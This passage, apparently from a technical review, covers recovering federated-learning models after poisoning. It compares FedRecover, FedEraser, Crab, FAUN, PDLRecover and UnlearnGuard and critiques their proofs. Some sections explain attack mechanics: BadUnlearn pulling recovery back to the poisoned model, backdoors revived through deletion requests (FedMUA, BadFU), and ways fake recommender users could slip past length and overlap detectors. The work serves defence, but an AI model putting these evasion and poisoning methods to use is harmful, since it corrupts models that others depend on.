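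In the experiments, which trained for 40 rounds, the server could start recovery from round 5, 6 or 7 when few clients were malicious, but only from round 2 or 3 when half were. Most of the rounds saved were therefore from the 40% of rounds that the server had not stored. Going back to an earlier model should save more rounds when an attack starts late, as PoisonFRS does.

If the server stored no malicious update from a round, it counts the attackers' influence in that round as zero. Jiang and colleagues take the absence of stored malicious updates as a sign that the attackers had little effect. This inference is risky for backdoors, because a malicious update can plant one even if its direction differs from the aggregate's.

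On handwritten digits, with half of the clients planting a backdoor, recovery raised accuracy from 47% to 88%, compared with 93% for retraining. About 10% of inputs with the trigger still received the attacker's label, which is roughly the share of test images that really belonged to that class. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while a β of 0.9 lowered it noticeably.

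### What Crab's certificate covers

Jiang and colleagues call the recovery certified because they prove a limit on the distance between Crab's model and a retrained one. They assume that the loss is smooth and the gradients are bounded. The proof adds up how far each model has moved from a common starting point w_s:

‖Crab's model − retrained model‖ ≤ ‖Crab's model − w_s‖ + ‖retrained model − w_s‖

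That starting point is the earlier model that Crab has chosen. Retraining from scratch starts from a new model, so the certificate does not cover any poison already in the chosen model. The proof would hold even if that model were thoroughly poisoned.

The limit also grows with the number of rounds, because both models may keep moving away from the start. In FedRecover's theorem, by contrast, each exact round shrinks the gap. The last step of Crab's proof also wrongly replaces the sum of two square roots with the square root of the sum, which is smaller (√9 + √16 is 7, but √25 is 5). An extra factor of √2 would repair that step, but an operator still could not use the certificate as evidence that the attack is gone.

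### FAUN: reversing the attack in the poisoned model

Recovery can also start from the final model and reverse a client's training. In *Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022; not the FedEraser paper), the departing client does this by raising the loss on its own data while keeping the model within a fixed distance of a reference model built from the other clients' models. A few rounds of ordinary training then repair the model. This suits a client that has asked to leave, but an attacker has no reason to cooperate.

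FAUN, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, carries out the reversal on the server. The server

1. averages each detected client's last ten updates to get ḡⁱ;
2. searches for a small addition δⁱ that makes this average as harmful as possible, judged by the model's loss on a small clean dataset;
3. averages ḡⁱ + δⁱ over all detected clients to get g*;
4. reverses g* in the model while applying new updates from the honest clients.

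It takes the first step once and repeats the others for about ten rounds. After that, the honest clients continue ordinary training, for 40 rounds in the main test. If ŵ is the model under repair, the second and fourth steps are

δⁱ = the δ of length at most ε that maximises L(ŵ − ḡⁱ − δ; clean data)

ŵ ← ŵ − η · A(honest updates) + λ · g*

Zhao and colleagues print a minus sign before the last term, but the plus sign used here fits the stated aim of cancelling the attack. Their server subtracts updates during training, so subtracting g* would repeat the attack. In the one-parameter example, the attacker sends −12, and subtracting this raises w, away from the minimum. The server has to add the −12, suitably scaled, to bring w back down.

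Averaging recovers the attack's direction only if the malicious updates point in similar directions. PoisonedFL never changes its signs, so the average of its updates should be accurate. Averaging works less well on the Fang attack, because its signs change often late in training and much of the average cancels out. An attacker that behaved honestly for ten rounds before being detected would be a bigger problem, since the server would then reverse honest contributions.

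The clean dataset helps mainly against untargeted attacks. A backdoor hardly affects the loss on clean inputs, so the search in the second step isn't guided towards it, and removing it depends on the average and on later training. FAUN still did well against the backdoors that Zhao and colleagues tested. Two reversal rounds brought the attack success rate on digits below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%.

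The reversal probably undoes only part of the attack. In the main test, six of 20 clients were malicious for 200 rounds, so plain averaging added the equivalent of about 60 average malicious updates (0.3 × 200) to the model. With λ = 1, ten rounds of reversal remove about ten, if the server applies the updates and the reversal on the same scale. Zhao and colleagues say that accuracy recovers mainly through the ordinary training afterwards. An operator who tries FAUN should also continue training the poisoned model without the reversal, to see how much the reversal adds.

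### Running time and client effort

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits after the Trim attack.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3 | 124 | 50 |
| FedRecover | 92.7 | 790 | 200 |
| FedEraser | 95.3 | 490 | 200 |
| Crab | 93.6 | 376 | 200 |
| Retraining | 97.8 | 406 | 200 |

FAUN saves time only by running fewer rounds, since each of its rounds took about 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 for retraining. Two of the methods it was compared with also ran more rounds than their designs require. FedEraser with its usual interval of two would need 100 rounds, and Crab would repeat at most 120.

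FAUN's designers ran the test themselves, with only 20 clients and IID data. They also tried FAUN on less evenly distributed data and harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy after the Trim attack from 31.3% to 82.2%, close to a retrained model's 84.5%. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison.

The times in the table include the server's work on its estimates, but the 88% reduction that Cao and colleagues report for FedRecover covers only the clients' work. With their default schedule, FedRecover would need the clients in only 42 of the 200 rounds, not counting any extra requests made when estimates are abnormal.

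By that count, the slowest method in the table requires the least from clients. FAUN needs the honest clients in all 50 of its rounds. FedEraser, with its usual settings, needs them in 100 rounds, but they do only half the normal training in each, so the total computation equals that of 50 full rounds.

If each round with clients took 18 minutes, as it did for the Japanese Gboard model, FedRecover's 42 rounds would take about 13 hours, FAUN's 50 rounds would take 15 hours and retraining would take 60 hours.

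### The conflict with secure aggregation

FedRecover, FedEraser, Crab and FAUN all use the updates of individual clients, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. If the server has stored only the sum of 20 updates, it cannot later remove the attackers' contribution or measure the length of any one client's update. FAUN needs updates from only the last ten rounds, but the server has to store them for every client because it does not know in advance which clients it will detect as attackers.

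Individual updates need protection because they can reveal the data used to compute them. In a gradient inversion attack, someone who has a client's update searches for an input that would produce the same gradient, which can recover a recognisable copy of a training image. Storing past updates on the server exposes many rounds to this attack at once, even to someone who breaks in long after training.

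An operator who keeps secure aggregation can still retrain from scratch or fine-tune the poisoned model on clean data, since neither requires a history of clients' individual updates. The operator would have to identify the malicious clients without using those updates.

### PDLRecover: a history in secret shares

In *PDLRecover*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to keep a history usable without exposing it. Their system has no server, so the clients send their contributions to each other and each computes the global model. They protect each update with Shamir's secret sharing, which makes a number the starting value of a random curve and gives each participant one point on that curve. Participants can recover the number by combining enough points to determine the curve, but a single point reveals nothing about it.

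Suppose two clients hold the secrets 3 and 5 and choose the lines 3 + 2x and 5 − x. One participant receives the lines' values at x = 1, which are 5 and 4, and adds them to get 9. Another receives the values at x = 2, which are 7 and 3, and adds them to get 10. The line through these two sums has the value 8 at x = 0, which is the sum of the secrets, and neither participant has learned the 3 or the 5.

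Each client stores the shares from each sender separately. After the malicious clients are removed, it adds up only the shares from the remaining clients. The clients can therefore obtain the sum over a group that they choose after training, which ordinary secure aggregation does not provide. Each client then applies FedRecover's correction to its own shares, and the clients combine the results into one estimate of the total update. As in FedRecover, they also compute exact updates at the start, at intervals and at the end.

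The weak point is the curvature estimate. Adding shares works because addition is linear, and Li and colleagues argue that the L-BFGS calculation is linear too. It is linear in the vector it multiplies, but not in the stored gradient changes, which the clients hold as shares. For example, suppose the model change is Δw = (1, 0) and the gradient change (2, 0) is split into (1, 1) and (1, −1). L-BFGS applied to the whole gradient change gives a curvature of 2 in the second direction, but its results for the two pieces add up to 4. The proof of correctness avoids this problem by defining the overall curvature as whatever the combined shares produce.

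Li and colleagues tested the method with 200 clients, up to 60 of them malicious. It took about a third less time than retraining. Its accuracy was 93.9% on digits and 93.2% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 95.4% and 94.9% for retraining. It also beat FedRecover by seven points on Fashion-MNIST, which is surprising because it makes the same kind of estimate under tighter restrictions. This suggests that the two methods ran under different conditions, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence that estimates from shares are reliable.

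The final exact rounds, 25 in the experiments, don't use secret sharing, so they lack its privacy protection. The earlier exact rounds do use it, so an operator could presumably use it in the final ones too. Even with secret sharing, a large enough group of colluding clients could pool their shares and reconstruct an honest client's update.

Secret sharing also moves the storage to the clients. In every round, each client stores a share from every other client, and each share is as large as a full update. For a model with a million parameters, 200 clients and 1,000 rounds, that comes to about 800 gigabytes per client at four bytes per number, far too much for a phone. Since the clients can recover only sums, the method works with plain averaging but not with a median or a trimmed mean.

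### What the removal itself can reveal

Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, found that removing a client can expose the data that the removal was meant to erase. Their attacker is a server that follows the protocol but keeps a log of every update. To reconstruct a removed client's data, the server

1. averages the client's logged updates, giving more weight to rounds in which that client sent a relatively long one;
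2. subtracts the model after removal from the model before it, which gives a second and noisier estimate of the client's gradient;
3. searches for an image whose gradient points in the same direction as these estimates, with weights of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

The attack produced recognisable images when each client held a single photograph. With eight photographs per client, it recovered only some of them, and those were blurred. Zhou and Zhu also assumed that the server knew the labels. The threat to a hospital with thousands of records is therefore unproven. The recovered images were clearer after FedEraser than after retraining, so the faster method may leak more private data.

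Most of the information came from the logged updates. Giving the difference between the two models a weight above 0.1 made the images worse, and an older attack that used only this difference recovered almost nothing from removed clients. Secure aggregation should therefore block most of this attack.

The difference between the models can still reveal what kind of data was removed. In another test, Zhou and Zhu removed whole classes of images and identified them from the change in the model's output layer. They succeeded every time with up to three classes and 80% of the time with four. This method needs no log, so any client that received both models could try it.

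A fake client has no data to expose, but a hacked hospital does, and so does an honest client that the detector flagged by mistake. Hiding the gradients can protect this data, but it makes the model less accurate. In tests on the removal of single images, Zhou and Zhu had the clients drop the smallest 60% of gradient entries, which stopped the reconstruction but reduced accuracy from 84% to 72%. Adding enough noise for a similar effect reduced it to 76%.

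### Choosing a method

Retraining is the safest choice if the clients are able to do it, because it needs no history and works with secure aggregation. FedRecover suits a stable group of organisations when their time is more limited than the server's storage. FAUN is worth trying when the server has some clean data and needs a working model quickly, but the operator should check carefully for remaining effects of the poisoning. FedEraser is a compromise for a server that has neither clean data nor room for a full history. Crab stores slightly less than FedEraser but usually needs more work from the clients. PDLRecover addresses the privacy problem most directly, but its curvature estimate needs independent testing before anyone relies on it.

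The table assumes a training run of 200 rounds and the settings each method's designers used. Storage is given as a share of all the updates clients sent.

| Method | Updates stored | Clean data needed | Rounds of client work | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | None | No | 200 | Works with secure aggregation |
| FedRecover | 100%, on the server | No | About 42 | Server sees every update |
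| FedEraser | 50%, on the server | No | 100, each with half the training | Server sees individual updates |
| Crab | 42%, on the server | Only to choose which rounds to store | Up to 120 | Server sees every update, then deletes some |
| FAUN | 5%, on the server | Yes, a small set | 50 | Server sees individual updates |
| PDLRecover | 100%, as shares on every client | No | About 55, plus estimates in the other rounds | Hides individual updates until the final rounds |

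## Recovering when some attackers remain, and checking the result

Retraining and FedRecover both use new updates from the remaining clients, so any attacker the detector missed can send false ones again. The operator needs to know how much damage this can do and how to tell whether the rebuilt model is clean.

### Detection errors and FedRecover

Cao and colleagues varied how many errors the detector made in their test on handwritten digits, where 20 of 100 clients carried out the Trim attack. They let up to half of the attackers escape detection, or wrongly removed up to half of the honest clients. The missed attackers attacked again whenever the server asked them for an exact update.

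FedRecover's test error rate stayed very close to that of retraining, and the clients saved about as much work as before. The exception was plain averaging when at least eight of the 20 attackers (40%) escaped detection. When eight escaped, they made up 9% of the 88 clients that took part in the recovery.

Performing similarly to the retrained model is a weak standard here, because retraining relied on the same faulty list of clients. If the missed attackers damage both models equally, the error rates will match even though both models are bad. The result does suggest that FedRecover seldom adds to the damage caused by a detection error.

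Cao and colleagues also tried a backdoor attack that compensates for detected attackers. If m attackers took part in training and m′ of them go undetected, each undetected attacker multiplies its scaling factor by m/m′. With five of 20 undetected, a factor of 10 becomes 40. The error rate rose slightly, but the attack success rate stayed low.

This test used only the trimmed mean, which would drop the remaining attackers' extreme values whatever their size. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, used a nearly identical set-up and found that 20 backdoor clients achieved a success rate of only 1% under the trimmed mean, even during training. The same backdoor reached 99% under plain averaging, so this test provides little evidence about recovery with that method.

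### How many openings a missed attacker gets

Cao and colleagues attribute FedRecover's tolerance of missed attackers to its small number of exact rounds, in which clients send new updates. With the default schedule, a missed attacker can send a new update in about 222 of 2,000 rounds (11%), compared with all 2,000 in retraining.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues support this. When 20% of clients used the Trim attack throughout training, plain averaging produced a model with an error rate of 23%. When 20% of clients used it only during recovery, FedRecover produced a model with an error rate of 6%, compared with 5% without an attack.

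However, a missed attacker can influence more than the exact rounds. If it also attacked during training, its stored updates are false, and the server bases its estimates in the other 1,778 rounds on them. The server sets the threshold for abnormal estimates so that at most one in a million stored coordinates exceeds it, so the false updates also raise the threshold. If missed attackers supplied 9% of the coordinates, the threshold will be about as high as their largest values.

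An attacker that behaved honestly in training can exploit the curvature estimate instead. Suppose the poisoned model was at w = 7, where a client with the loss (w − 1)² sent its true gradient, 12. In an exact round of the recovery, the rebuilt model is at 1.5 and the client sends −12 instead of the true gradient, 1. From this pair the server calculates a curvature of

(−12 − 12) / (1.5 − 7) ≈ 4.36

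If neither model has moved much by the next round, the server's estimate for this client is 12 + 4.36 · (1.5 − 7) = −12. The server has reproduced the false update without asking the client for it. One false update can therefore affect all nine estimated rounds before the next exact round, unless the abnormality check catches it.

### BadUnlearn: pulling the model back

An attacker who plans for the whole recovery can do better than the Trim attack, which only optimises how far the attackers can move the aggregate in a single round. Cao and colleagues argue that Trim is already the best untargeted attack during recovery because it solves the same optimisation problem however many attackers are left, but that problem doesn't account for planning across rounds.

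Wang and colleagues designed such an attack, BadUnlearn, which aims to make the rebuilt model resemble the poisoned one. The attackers know the final poisoned model, w̄_T, because the server sent it to its clients. In each exact round they look for updates that

minimise ‖w̄_T − A(g¹, …, gⁿ)‖

The search covers only vectors of the form w̄_T − ε · sign(w̄_T), with ε adjusted by trial and error. The formula compares a model with an aggregated update, so it makes sense only if clients report whole models, but elsewhere in the paper clients report gradients. The idea resembles MPAF but uses the poisoned model in place of a random one.

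The test used only handwritten digits. In training, 20 of 100 clients carried out the Trim attack, and the server then removed all 20. Of the 80 clients left, 16 attacked during recovery. These 16 had behaved honestly until then, so a detector could not have identified them from their earlier updates. In effect, the attacker controlled 36 of the original 100 clients and gave up 20 of them.

The table shows test error rates in per cent. The last two rows are for the distance (Dist) and direction (Dir) versions of UnlearnGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose.

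| Model | Plain averaging | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 23 | 41 | 20 |
| Retrained, no attack | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| FedRecover, no attack in recovery | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| FedRecover, Trim attack in recovery | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| FedRecover, BadUnlearn | 24 | 39 | 23 |
| UnlearnGuard-Dist, BadUnlearn | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| UnlearnGuard-Dir, BadUnlearn | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Under BadUnlearn, FedRecover's error rate returned almost exactly to that of the poisoned model. The Trim attack had the same opportunities to interfere but did far less damage, perhaps because its direction changes as the model converges, while BadUnlearn always pulls the model towards the same point. When the original training had been clean, BadUnlearn left FedRecover's error rate at 6% or 7%, as one would expect if the attackers were pulling the model towards a good one.

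In the trimmed-mean column, FedRecover's 23% error rate overstates the effect of BadUnlearn. The error rate was already 15% without any attack during recovery, about twice what Cao and colleagues measured, so BadUnlearn added only eight points.

BadUnlearn can also bring back a backdoor. With plain averaging, FedRecover reduced the attack success rate to 0% when there was no BadUnlearn attack, but the rate was 98% with BadUnlearn, while the test error rate was only 4%. Under the median and the trimmed mean, the backdoor had not worked in training, and its success rate stayed at 3% or below.

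The attackers need little information. When they saw only their own updates and did not know the aggregation rule, FedRecover's error rates were 22%, 38% and 23%, nearly the same as when they had full knowledge. The share of attackers in the recovery matters more. As it rose from 5% to 50%, the error rate rose from 12% to 89%, which is close to random guessing among ten digits and far worse than any of the poisoned models. At a 50% share, the attack therefore makes the new model useless instead of reproducing the poisoned one.

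Recovery sometimes made the poisoned model worse. With FLAME as the aggregation rule, the model had an error rate of 6% after the Trim attack, and FedRecover under BadUnlearn raised it to 21%. With Krum, the rate rose from 10% to 16%. UnlearnGuard avoided most of this harm but did not improve on the poisoned model under either rule. An operator who faces an untargeted attack should measure the damage before starting a recovery.

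### UnlearnGuard: checking the estimates

UnlearnGuard calculates estimated updates as FedRecover does, then compares each one with what the same client sent in the original run. In round t, the distance version accepts the estimate ĝₜ if

max ‖ĝₜ − ḡₐ‖ ≤ max ‖ḡ_b − ḡ_c‖

where a, b and c each range over the rounds from t − 5 to t, and ḡ is the client's stored update. The estimate must be no further from any stored update than the two most distant stored updates are from each other. If a client's stored values for one coordinate lie between 2.0 and 2.6, an estimate of 2.4 passes and an estimate of 3.0 fails. After a failure, the server asks the client for an exact update.

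The clients computed the stored updates on the poisoned model, so the comparison can favour wrong estimates. In the one-parameter example, an honest client's stored updates are all close to 12, while its true gradient at the rebuilt model is 1. The check would reject a correct estimate of 1 and accept a useless one of 12. If the client is honest, a rejection does not harm accuracy, but the client has to compute an exact update. After a severe attack, the server might request exact updates in most rounds, which would bring the method close to retraining. Wang and colleagues do not report how many exact updates their clients computed, so we do not know how much computation the method saves.

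Another weakness is that the check applies only to estimated updates. BadUnlearn works through exact updates, which the server in the published algorithm accepts without testing their distance or direction. An attacker whose estimated update fails the check even gets an extra chance to attack.

It is therefore unclear why UnlearnGuard did so well. Its algorithm schedules exact updates in only the first five rounds, compared with about 222 rounds for FedRecover, so the remaining attackers may have had fewer chances to interfere. But FedRecover did badly on digits without periodic correction, so UnlearnGuard probably needed many more exact updates than scheduled. A fairer test would count the exact updates UnlearnGuard requests and allow FedRecover the same number.

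Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the filter. Against this attacker, the distance version had error rates of 6% to 16%, and the direction version had error rates of 5% to 8%. These results are good, but they come from one small classifier.

The direction version addresses a weakness of the distance test, which a very short update can pass whatever its direction. It measures the cosine between updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The published condition is

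max cos(ĝₜ, ḡₐ) ≤ max cos(ḡ_b, ḡ_c)

This sets an upper limit on similarity where the stated purpose requires a lower one. As printed, it also lets b and c be the same round. The right side is then 1, which no cosine exceeds, so the condition rejects nothing. Requiring b and c to differ would not be enough, because an estimate that points away from every stored update would still pass. A condition that fits the purpose is

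min cos(ĝₜ, ḡₐ) ≥ min cos(ḡ_b, ḡ_c)

If the least similar pair of stored updates has a cosine of 0.6, the printed formula accepts an estimate with a cosine of −0.9, which the intended version would reject. The experiments may have used the intended version, but an operator who copies the printed formula would get no protection from it. The only remaining safeguard would be the next step, which rescales an accepted estimate to the median length of the client's stored updates.

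### What the robustness theorem covers

Wang and colleagues call UnlearnGuard provably robust against both existing poisoning attacks and BadUnlearn. Their theorem bounds the distance between the rebuilt model and a retrained one, but it assumes that the server detected every malicious client during training. The theorem therefore doesn't cover BadUnlearn, which is possible only when the server missed some of those clients.

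The limit is identical to the one in FedRecover's theorem. The proof treats every exact update as an honest gradient and uses the filter only to determine which rounds use estimates. Because the theorem applies equally to FedRecover, which BadUnlearn defeats, it cannot show that UnlearnGuard withstands the attack. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) repeats the claim that UnlearnGuard's corrections converge towards a retrained model but omits the assumption that exact updates are honest.

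A theorem for the attacked case would need another term. Suppose a share f of the clients in the recovery are attackers, and each false update lies at most a distance D from the honest average. With plain averaging, a round that includes false updates can widen the gap between the models by at most ηfD. By the same reasoning as for estimation errors, these increases can accumulate to about 2fD/μ, where μ is the lowest curvature of the loss. If one client in five is an attacker, that is 0.4D/μ. The term is useful only if something limits D. The distance version of UnlearnGuard does not limit exact updates, but an operator could clip them.

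### When the removal request is the attack

A server that lets clients withdraw data faces another risk, because a removal request can itself be malicious. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a client uses such a request to make the model misclassify a specific record belonging to someone else. In the paper's example, a bank wants a rival's customer to receive a low credit rating.

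The attacker first estimates which of its own training examples most help the model classify the target correctly. It then asks the server to remove information about those examples, but alters their features so they resemble the target. This removes more of what the model learned about the target than an honest request would.

With two malicious clients and requests that covered 0.3% of the data, the attack succeeded on an average of 84% to 93% of targets, depending on which of three datasets was used. Honest removal caused at most 8% of the targets to be misclassified. Average test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum made little difference, but uneven data weakened the attack, lowering its success rate on digits from 84% to 49%. These systems had only 10 or 20 clients. The attack was much weaker in larger systems, where the two attackers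 made up about 3% of clients.

Chen, Lin and colleagues noticed that the malicious clients sent unusually long updates in the first rounds after a request. In their defence, the server finds these outliers and multiplies them by a factor such as 0.1 or 0.5. An attacker could respond by sending shorter updates, but this would weaken the attack somewhat.

*BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-removal request that activates a hidden backdoor. During training, a malicious client holds some images with a trigger and a false label, and others with the same trigger and the correct label. The correctly labelled images keep the backdoor from working. The client later asks the server to remove only the correctly labelled images, as it is entitled to do. Even retraining from scratch would then produce a backdoored model, because the falsely labelled images remain.

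The operator can block both attacks by treating any deletion request as a request to remove the whole client. The falsely labelled images are then removed too, and the client takes no part in the recovery. However, an honest client who wants to delete only a few records also loses its place in the system.

### Judging a recovered model

An operator needs a faster recovery method when retraining the full model is impractical, so it has to compare the method with retraining on a smaller run. It can take a few dozen trusted clients, add simulated attackers and leave some of the attackers undetected. It should then compare the recovered model with several models retrained without any attackers, because retraining gives slightly different results each time. The method passes if the recovered model's error rate is within the range of the retrained models' error rates.

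Results from a short run can be misleading, however, because FedRecover uses exact updates in a larger share of its rounds. Its estimates have less time to become inaccurate, and undetected attackers can submit malicious updates in a larger share of rounds. The comparison also cannot reveal a backdoor that retraining would reproduce, as in *BadFU*.

For the full model, the operator should measure the test error rate on clean data, both overall and for each class, and compare these rates with the poisoned model's. The test set must be large enough, because if the true error rate is 5%, the measured rate can easily be off by 1.4 percentage points in either direction with 1,000 examples, and by 0.4 with 10,000. A model with a low error rate can still have a backdoor or be affected by an attack on a few individuals, such as FedMUA's.

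The attack success rate would reveal a backdoor directly, but the operator needs the trigger to measure it. A user's report of a strange prediction may supply the trigger. The operator can then compare the rate with that of a model that never learned the backdoor. A low rate rules out only the backdoor that uses that trigger, and the attackers may have planted others.

Some researchers also test whether the model still contains information about the malicious clients' data. In membership inference, a tester guesses from the model's behaviour whether a record was in the training data. If half of the tested records were, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and a higher rate suggests that the model contains information about them. After recovery from the Trim attack on digits, Zhao and colleagues measured the following rates, in per cent.

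| Method | Membership inference |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 48.3 |
| FAUN | 51.9 |
| Crab | 57.9 |
| FedRecover | 58.2 |
| FedEraser | 69.3 |

These rates do not reliably indicate whether the effects of the poisoning are gone. In the Trim attack, the clients construct false updates instead of training on their data, so a model can retain no trace of that data and still be damaged. FedEraser had the worst rate, although its model was more accurate than Crab's and FedRecover's. That rate is also hard to attribute to memory of the removed clients' data, because FedEraser rebuilds the model without their updates. Measuring these rates also requires the malicious clients' data, which the server does not have outside a simulation, and fake clients have no data. *FedUP* (2025) has the same limitation because it measures accuracy on the malicious clients' data before and after removal.

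The last test is to continue ordinary training with the remaining clients for a while before releasing the model. If the error rate climbs, or a known trigger starts to work again, the server has probably missed some attackers. The new updates also give the detector more evidence. The operator can compare them with the same clients' behaviour in the original run, which should reveal any client that was honest then but attacks now.

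Further training can also make a poor recovery look better than it was, because genuine updates gradually weaken a backdoor. The operator should therefore save and test the recovered model before this trial begins. An attacker that stayed honest throughout the original training can also stay honest through the trial, so the operator should keep clipping updates and running the detector after release, and keep the saved copy in case the attack resumes.

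## Detecting fake users and recovering a federated recommender

Fake users are hard to detect in a recommender because genuine users' updates differ greatly from one another. Rong and colleagues also note that genuine devices often add random noise to their updates for privacy, which makes false updates even harder to recognise.

### What the PoisonFRS plot shows

Yin and colleagues tested whether a server could recognise the fake users in PoisonFRS, their attack that moves an obscure item above the popular ones in recommendations. They plotted the updates that genuine and fake users sent for the target item in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. The points for the two groups were thoroughly mixed, so Yin and colleagues concluded that the server cannot detect the attack.

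The plot is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Yin and colleagues did not run a detector. t-SNE reduces each update to two numbers and mainly preserves which points are near neighbours. It can stretch or shrink distances, so an update that is ten times too long may not look unusual. The overlap therefore shows only that this projection does not separate the users, although separate clusters would have shown that a detector could work.

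The round plotted also affects how much the fake and genuine updates overlap. In the first round of the attack, a fake user sends an update that covers the whole distance from the target's position to its goal. Once the target has reached the goal, the fake user only has to undo what genuine users changed since the last round, so its updates become short. A plot of later rounds could therefore show overlap even if a plot of the first round would have revealed the attack.

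The plot also covers only the target item in each upload. A test based on the inner-product recommender's update equations could use the whole upload. If a device takes one gradient step, every item vector it sends is a positive or negative multiple of the user embedding pᵤ, so all of them lie along one line. A PoisonFRS user sends v* − vₐ for the target and unrelated corrections in many directions for the filler items. The test could therefore catch even the single fake user that was enough to defeat every aggregation rule on Steam. It would fail if devices took several steps, added noise or computed scores with a neural network. An attacker could also pass it by making the filler updates parallel to the target's, which would barely weaken the attack because the filler items hardly affect it.

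### Item counts and identical updates

Yin and colleagues considered two simpler signs of an attack. The first is the number of items a user updates. On Yelp, a fake user updated 83 different filler items over the whole attack. Genuine users updated between 28 and 2,046 items, with a mean of 76, so the count does not distinguish fake users from genuine ones.

The choice of items might reveal fake users. All fake users rank the items by the same rule, so they choose the same 59 filler items in each round. Two genuine Yelp users who each updated 76 random items out of 25,602 would have about 0.2 items in common on average. Real users overlap more than this because many of them update the same popular items, but two of them would hardly ever share 60 items. An attacker could avoid the overlap between fake users by choosing filler items at random.

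The second sign is that fake users who attack in the same round send identical vectors for the target. Yin and colleagues therefore added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every coordinate. On Yelp, with 0.03% to 0.5% fake users, the target's HR@5 stayed between 0.72 and 0.79, about the same as without noise.

Noise of that size should itself reveal the fake users. With the learning rate of 0.05 in these experiments, a genuine user's update for a comparison item is at most 0.05 times as long as the user embedding, or 0.1 for a user embedding of length 2. If the embeddings have 32 coordinates, the noise alone has a length of about 5.7, so a simple limit on update length would catch it.

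An attacker can stay under such a limit by moving the target item in small steps over many rounds. In the earlier two-dimensional example of PoisonFRS, the target must move about 3.1 from an unpopular item's position to its goal. In steps of 0.05, that takes about 62 rounds if genuine updates do not push it back. Yin and colleagues' attack had 250 rounds.

### Detectors tested on recommenders

*FedAttack* tests a server that has a large advantage because it can learn from samples of the attacks. The researchers first ran several attacks on MovieLens-1M and collected the malicious gradients. They trained a neural network to recognise these gradients by comparing each client's gradient with the average, then used it as a filter in a second run. The filter weakened every attack, but it could hardly detect FedAttack itself. FedAttack's malicious clients train normally on misleading pairs of items,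 so their updates have the same form as genuine ones. A detector without samples of the attack would probably do worse.

*Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* (2022) introduced ClusterAttack and a defence called UNION. ClusterAttack reduced recommendation accuracy by 15.49% with 0.5% malicious clients. In UNION, genuine clients train the item embeddings to spread out evenly, and the server rejects updates that would bunch them together. Combining UNION with Multi-Krum or norm clipping protected the recommender well against several untargeted attacks, even with 5% malicious clients. UNION would probably miss a promotion attack, because moving one item among thousands barely changes how evenly the embeddings are spread.

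### Following items instead of users

FLDetector and similar methods need at least two updates from the same user. Mi and colleagues note that a federated recommender can have millions of clients. If the server draws 1,000 of a million users in each of 300 rounds, only about 4% of users will take part more than once. For those who take part twice, the server would have to predict the second update from one sent about 100 rounds earlier, on average.

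Even a device that participates often may send updates that have little in common. If a device with Steam's average of 31 interactions draws a new random comparison item for each interaction every round, two of its uploads will share the liked items but, on average, only about 0.2 comparison items. For an obscure target, the server also has few genuine updates to compare with the false ones. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025) gives this scarcity as the reason some attacks choose the least popular items.

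A PoisonFRS user would also look consistent. Its update v* − vₐ depends only on the target's position, so if the target moves by some vector, the next update changes by the opposite vector. A server that estimated the curvature separately for each user could predict these updates exactly.

Items, unlike users, are present in every round, so the server can record how long each item's embedding is and how far it has moved. Because PoisonFRS depends on greatly lengthening the target item's embedding, an alarm for obscure items with unusually long embeddings should catch the attack or force the attacker to weaken it. A new release that quickly becomes popular could also trigger the alarm, so the operator should investigate flagged items rather than remove them automatically. This proposal is based on how the attack works, and an operator would need to test it.

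### How FRU stores a history on users' devices

*Federated Unlearning for On-Device Recommendation* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2022) introduces FRU, which it describes as the first method for removing users from a federated recommender. FRU adapts FedEraser, which keeps the length of an old update and replaces its direction. The main difference is that each device stores its own history, because storage on the server would grow with the number of users.

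In each round of the original training, a device that takes part

1. selects half as many comparison items as usual, at random from those closest to the user embedding or to the average of the items the user liked;
2. trains on them and ranks its item updates by length;
3. stores the longest half of these updates, together with its current user embedding.

Items close to the user's taste are harder to distinguish from liked ones, so the model learns more from each comparison. In a test without attackers, choosing these items for comparison worked almost as well with half as many items as random selection did with the full number. Dropping the shortest updates loses little because the items they affect were already well trained or receive updates from many other users.

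The history is small. In the Steam experiment, training lasted 200 rounds and the server selected 10% of users each time, so a device took part about 20 times. With 30 liked items and four comparison items for each before the reduction, it stored

20 · 0.5 · 30 · (1 + 0.5 · 4) = 900 item updates

Each stored change consists of 64 four-byte numbers, so the total is about 230 kilobytes. Storing a change for all 5,134 games in each of those rounds would take 26 megabytes.

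### How FRU corrects the old updates

After detecting the malicious users, the server returns to the initial model, or to the model from the round in which the first of them joined. It then repeats the later rounds. In each one

1. the server calls on the same users as in the original round, without the removed ones;
2. each device trains on the rebuilt item embeddings for a tenth of the usual number of local passes, and sends both the new update and the stored one;
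3. the server averages the new updates to get Ĝ and the stored ones to get Ḡ, and corrects the item embeddings by ‖Ḡ‖ · Ĝ / ‖Ĝ‖;
4. each device applies the new change to its user embedding without rescaling it.

FedEraser rescales each client's update separately, while FRU rescales only the average. With plain averaging, the server in FRU needs only two sums, so FRU could in principle work with secure aggregation, although detecting the malicious users would still be a problem.

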